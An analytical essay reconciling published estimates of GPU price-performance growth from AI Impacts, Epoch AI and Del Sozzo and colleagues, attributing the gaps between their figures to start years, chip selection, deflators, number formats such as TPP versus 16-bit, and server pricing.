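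AI Impacts concluded that 32-bit price-performance doubles every 5.1 years, while Epoch AI's 2022 study found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Two other published results lie between these figures, so the reader can move from one to the other in three steps.

| Series | Doubling time (years) | Orders of magnitude per year | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, street prices | 5.1 | 0.059 | – |
| AI Impacts, release prices | 3.8 | 0.080 | 0.021 |
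| Epoch AI, best GPU of each month | 2.95 | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 | 0.122 | 0.020 |

The first step looks more than twice as large as the last when measured in years of doubling time, but each is about a third of the gap when measured in slopes. The steps differ much more in how well anyone can explain them.

The 5.1-year doubling time uses release prices from 2007 onward, while the 3.8-year figure uses street prices from 2011 onward. AI Impacts also calculated a release-price trend from 2011, which doubles every 4.1 years. The later start therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the difference in growth rate between the 5.1-year and 3.8-year figures. The rest isn't purely an effect of the kind of price, because the two series use different lists of GPUs and price-performance can worsen over time only in the street-price series.

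The difference between the 3.8-year and 2.95-year doubling times can't be explained from published figures. Both series track the 32-bit price-performance of the best GPUs, but they use different datasets, end at different dates (January 2020 and 2021) and define the best GPU differently. They may also differ in whether they adjust prices for inflation. No published result changes only one of these factors.

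Adjusting for inflation probably widens the disagreement slightly. If Epoch AI's prices are nominal, converting them to real dollars at 2 percent inflation raises its slope to 0.111 and the step from 0.022 to 0.031. The different end dates can't fully explain the disagreement either, because the two sources already disagree about 2011 to 2015.

Existing data is enough to settle part of this. AI Impacts published its spreadsheets, so anyone could pick the best GPU of each month from its spreadsheet and see how much of the step comes from the frontier rule. Cutting Epoch AI's series off at the start of 2020 would show the effect of the end date. Only Epoch AI can do that, because it published the code for its figures but not the data.

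Only the last step, from 2.95 to 2.46 years, has a single known cause. Epoch AI keeps the data, years and prices the same but fits the line to all the GPUs instead of the best ones. This step accounts for about a third of the gap between the two studies. Another third is mostly due to price, and the remaining third has a mixture of causes.

### Nvidia's GPUs and Epoch AI's 30 percent

The next table lists growth rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues beside the Epoch AI rates they use for comparison. The last column shows growth in price, calculated by dividing growth in performance by growth in performance per dollar.

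| Source and precision | Performance, yearly growth | Performance per dollar, yearly growth | Implied price change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 51% | 31% | +15% |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit | 28% | 30% | −2% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 62% | 41% | +15% |
| Epoch AI, 16-bit | 36% | 30% | +5% |

At 32-bit precision, the two sources show almost the same growth in performance per dollar. Raw performance grows nearly twice as fast in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, but GPU prices in that data also rose by about 15 percent a year, which offsets the faster growth.

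The agreement is not very reassuring, because Epoch AI's rows imply that prices fell at one precision and rose at the other, which can't be true of a single set of chips. The contradiction probably arises because the 28 and 36 percent rates describe many kinds of machine-learning hardware, while the 30 percent rate appears to be Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for leading data-center GPUs, including the cost of the server.

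At 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues' per-dollar rate is 11 percentage points higher than Epoch AI's 30 percent. One of their two explanations, the variety of Epoch AI's devices, can't account for this gap if the 30 percent comes from a narrow list of leading GPUs. The other, that Epoch AI treats tensor cores separately, is hard to reconcile with the 32-bit rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores at 32 bits too, so their rate there should also be well above Epoch AI's, but it is only one point higher.

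Epoch AI's description of the 2024 method specifies the price and the deflator but not the number format, which can be guessed from the server prices above. For the V100, A100 and H100, performance per dollar of server grows 32 percent a year with 16-bit tensor cores and 17 percent with ordinary 32-bit units. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 percent is close to the first figure, so it probably counts tensor cores, though with three chips the match could be luck. If it does count them, neither of the two explanations applies to the per-dollar gap.

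The starting year is then the best remaining explanation for the published gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues' series begins in 2007, so it includes the whole jump from ordinary units to tensor cores, which a series beginning with the V100 misses because that chip already has them. In the six-chip calculation, leaving out the P100 cuts 16-bit growth from 31 to 20 percent a year, a drop of about as many percentage points as the published gap. Including the server has the opposite effect, doubling growth from the V100 to the H100 from 16 to 32 percent a year. The published gap may be what is left after these two effects partly cancel.

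Adjusting for inflation widens the gap from 11 to 14 percentage points. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit rate rises to about 44 percent a year in real dollars, while Epoch AI's 30 percent is already adjusted. The gap is 12 points if Epoch AI's figure is also converted to consumer prices.

### From 30 to 49 percent

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate gives a much faster rate of improvement than its 2024 estimate. Epoch AI changed most of its method between the two, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

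| Choice | 2024 estimate: 30% a year | 2026 estimate: 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leading data-center GPUs | 24 accelerators from six designers |
| Weights | None described | Share of each quarter's spending |
| Unit | Not named in the method | TPP |
| Price | One eighth of a DGX server at release | GPU or module alone; procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's chips |
| Later price changes | None | Only for the H100 and H200 |
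| Deflator | Producer price index for the data industry | Consumer price index |
| Years | By release date of each GPU | Purchases from 2023 to 2025 |

The choice of deflator accounts for only roughly an eighth of the difference in slope. Switching the older estimate to consumer prices raises it from 30 to about 32 percent.

The change of price probably explains little as well, though it has a large effect on the older chips. In its sales model, Epoch AI cites a price for an H100 server about 38 percent above that of its GPUs, and describes the premium for Blackwell racks as broadly similar. If the GPUs' share of the total price stayed the same between generations, the trend from 2023 to 2025 is the same with or without the rest of the server.

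The spending weights probably explain little too, since they mainly delay progress until buyers switch to the new chips.

That leaves the unit and the years, which work together. The six-chip data can show how, using end points and 3 percent inflation:

| Period | 16-bit performance per real dollar | TPP per real dollar |
|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100 | 20% a year | 20% a year |
| H100 to B300 | 26% a year | 46% a year |

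Progress was only slightly faster after the H100 than before it when measured at a fixed 16 bits, but more than twice as fast when measured in TPP. The B300's extra 4-bit speed accounts for the whole difference between the two columns. Switching from 16-bit speed to TPP would have made no difference to these chips before the B300, and the newer years would have looked fairly ordinary without the switch. The gap therefore can't be divided into one share for the choice of unit and another for the choice of years.

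In Epoch AI's series, replacing the GB300's 4-bit peak with its 8-bit peak lowers growth from 49 to 40 percent a year, which removes nearly half of the difference from the 2024 estimate. That change and the deflator together account for about 60 percent of the difference. The rest comes from the years covered, the wider list of chips and the weights, but Epoch AI hasn't published how much each contributes.

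Part of the remaining difference may come from the prices used for the newest chips. In the six-chip table, a B300 costs 1.33 times as much as an H100 at launch. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the ratio at 1.68, based on sellers' asking prices for new eight-GPU servers, and a B300 price of $55,000 would make it 1.83. At $55,000, growth in TPP per real dollar from the H100 to the B300 falls from 46 to 30 percent a year.
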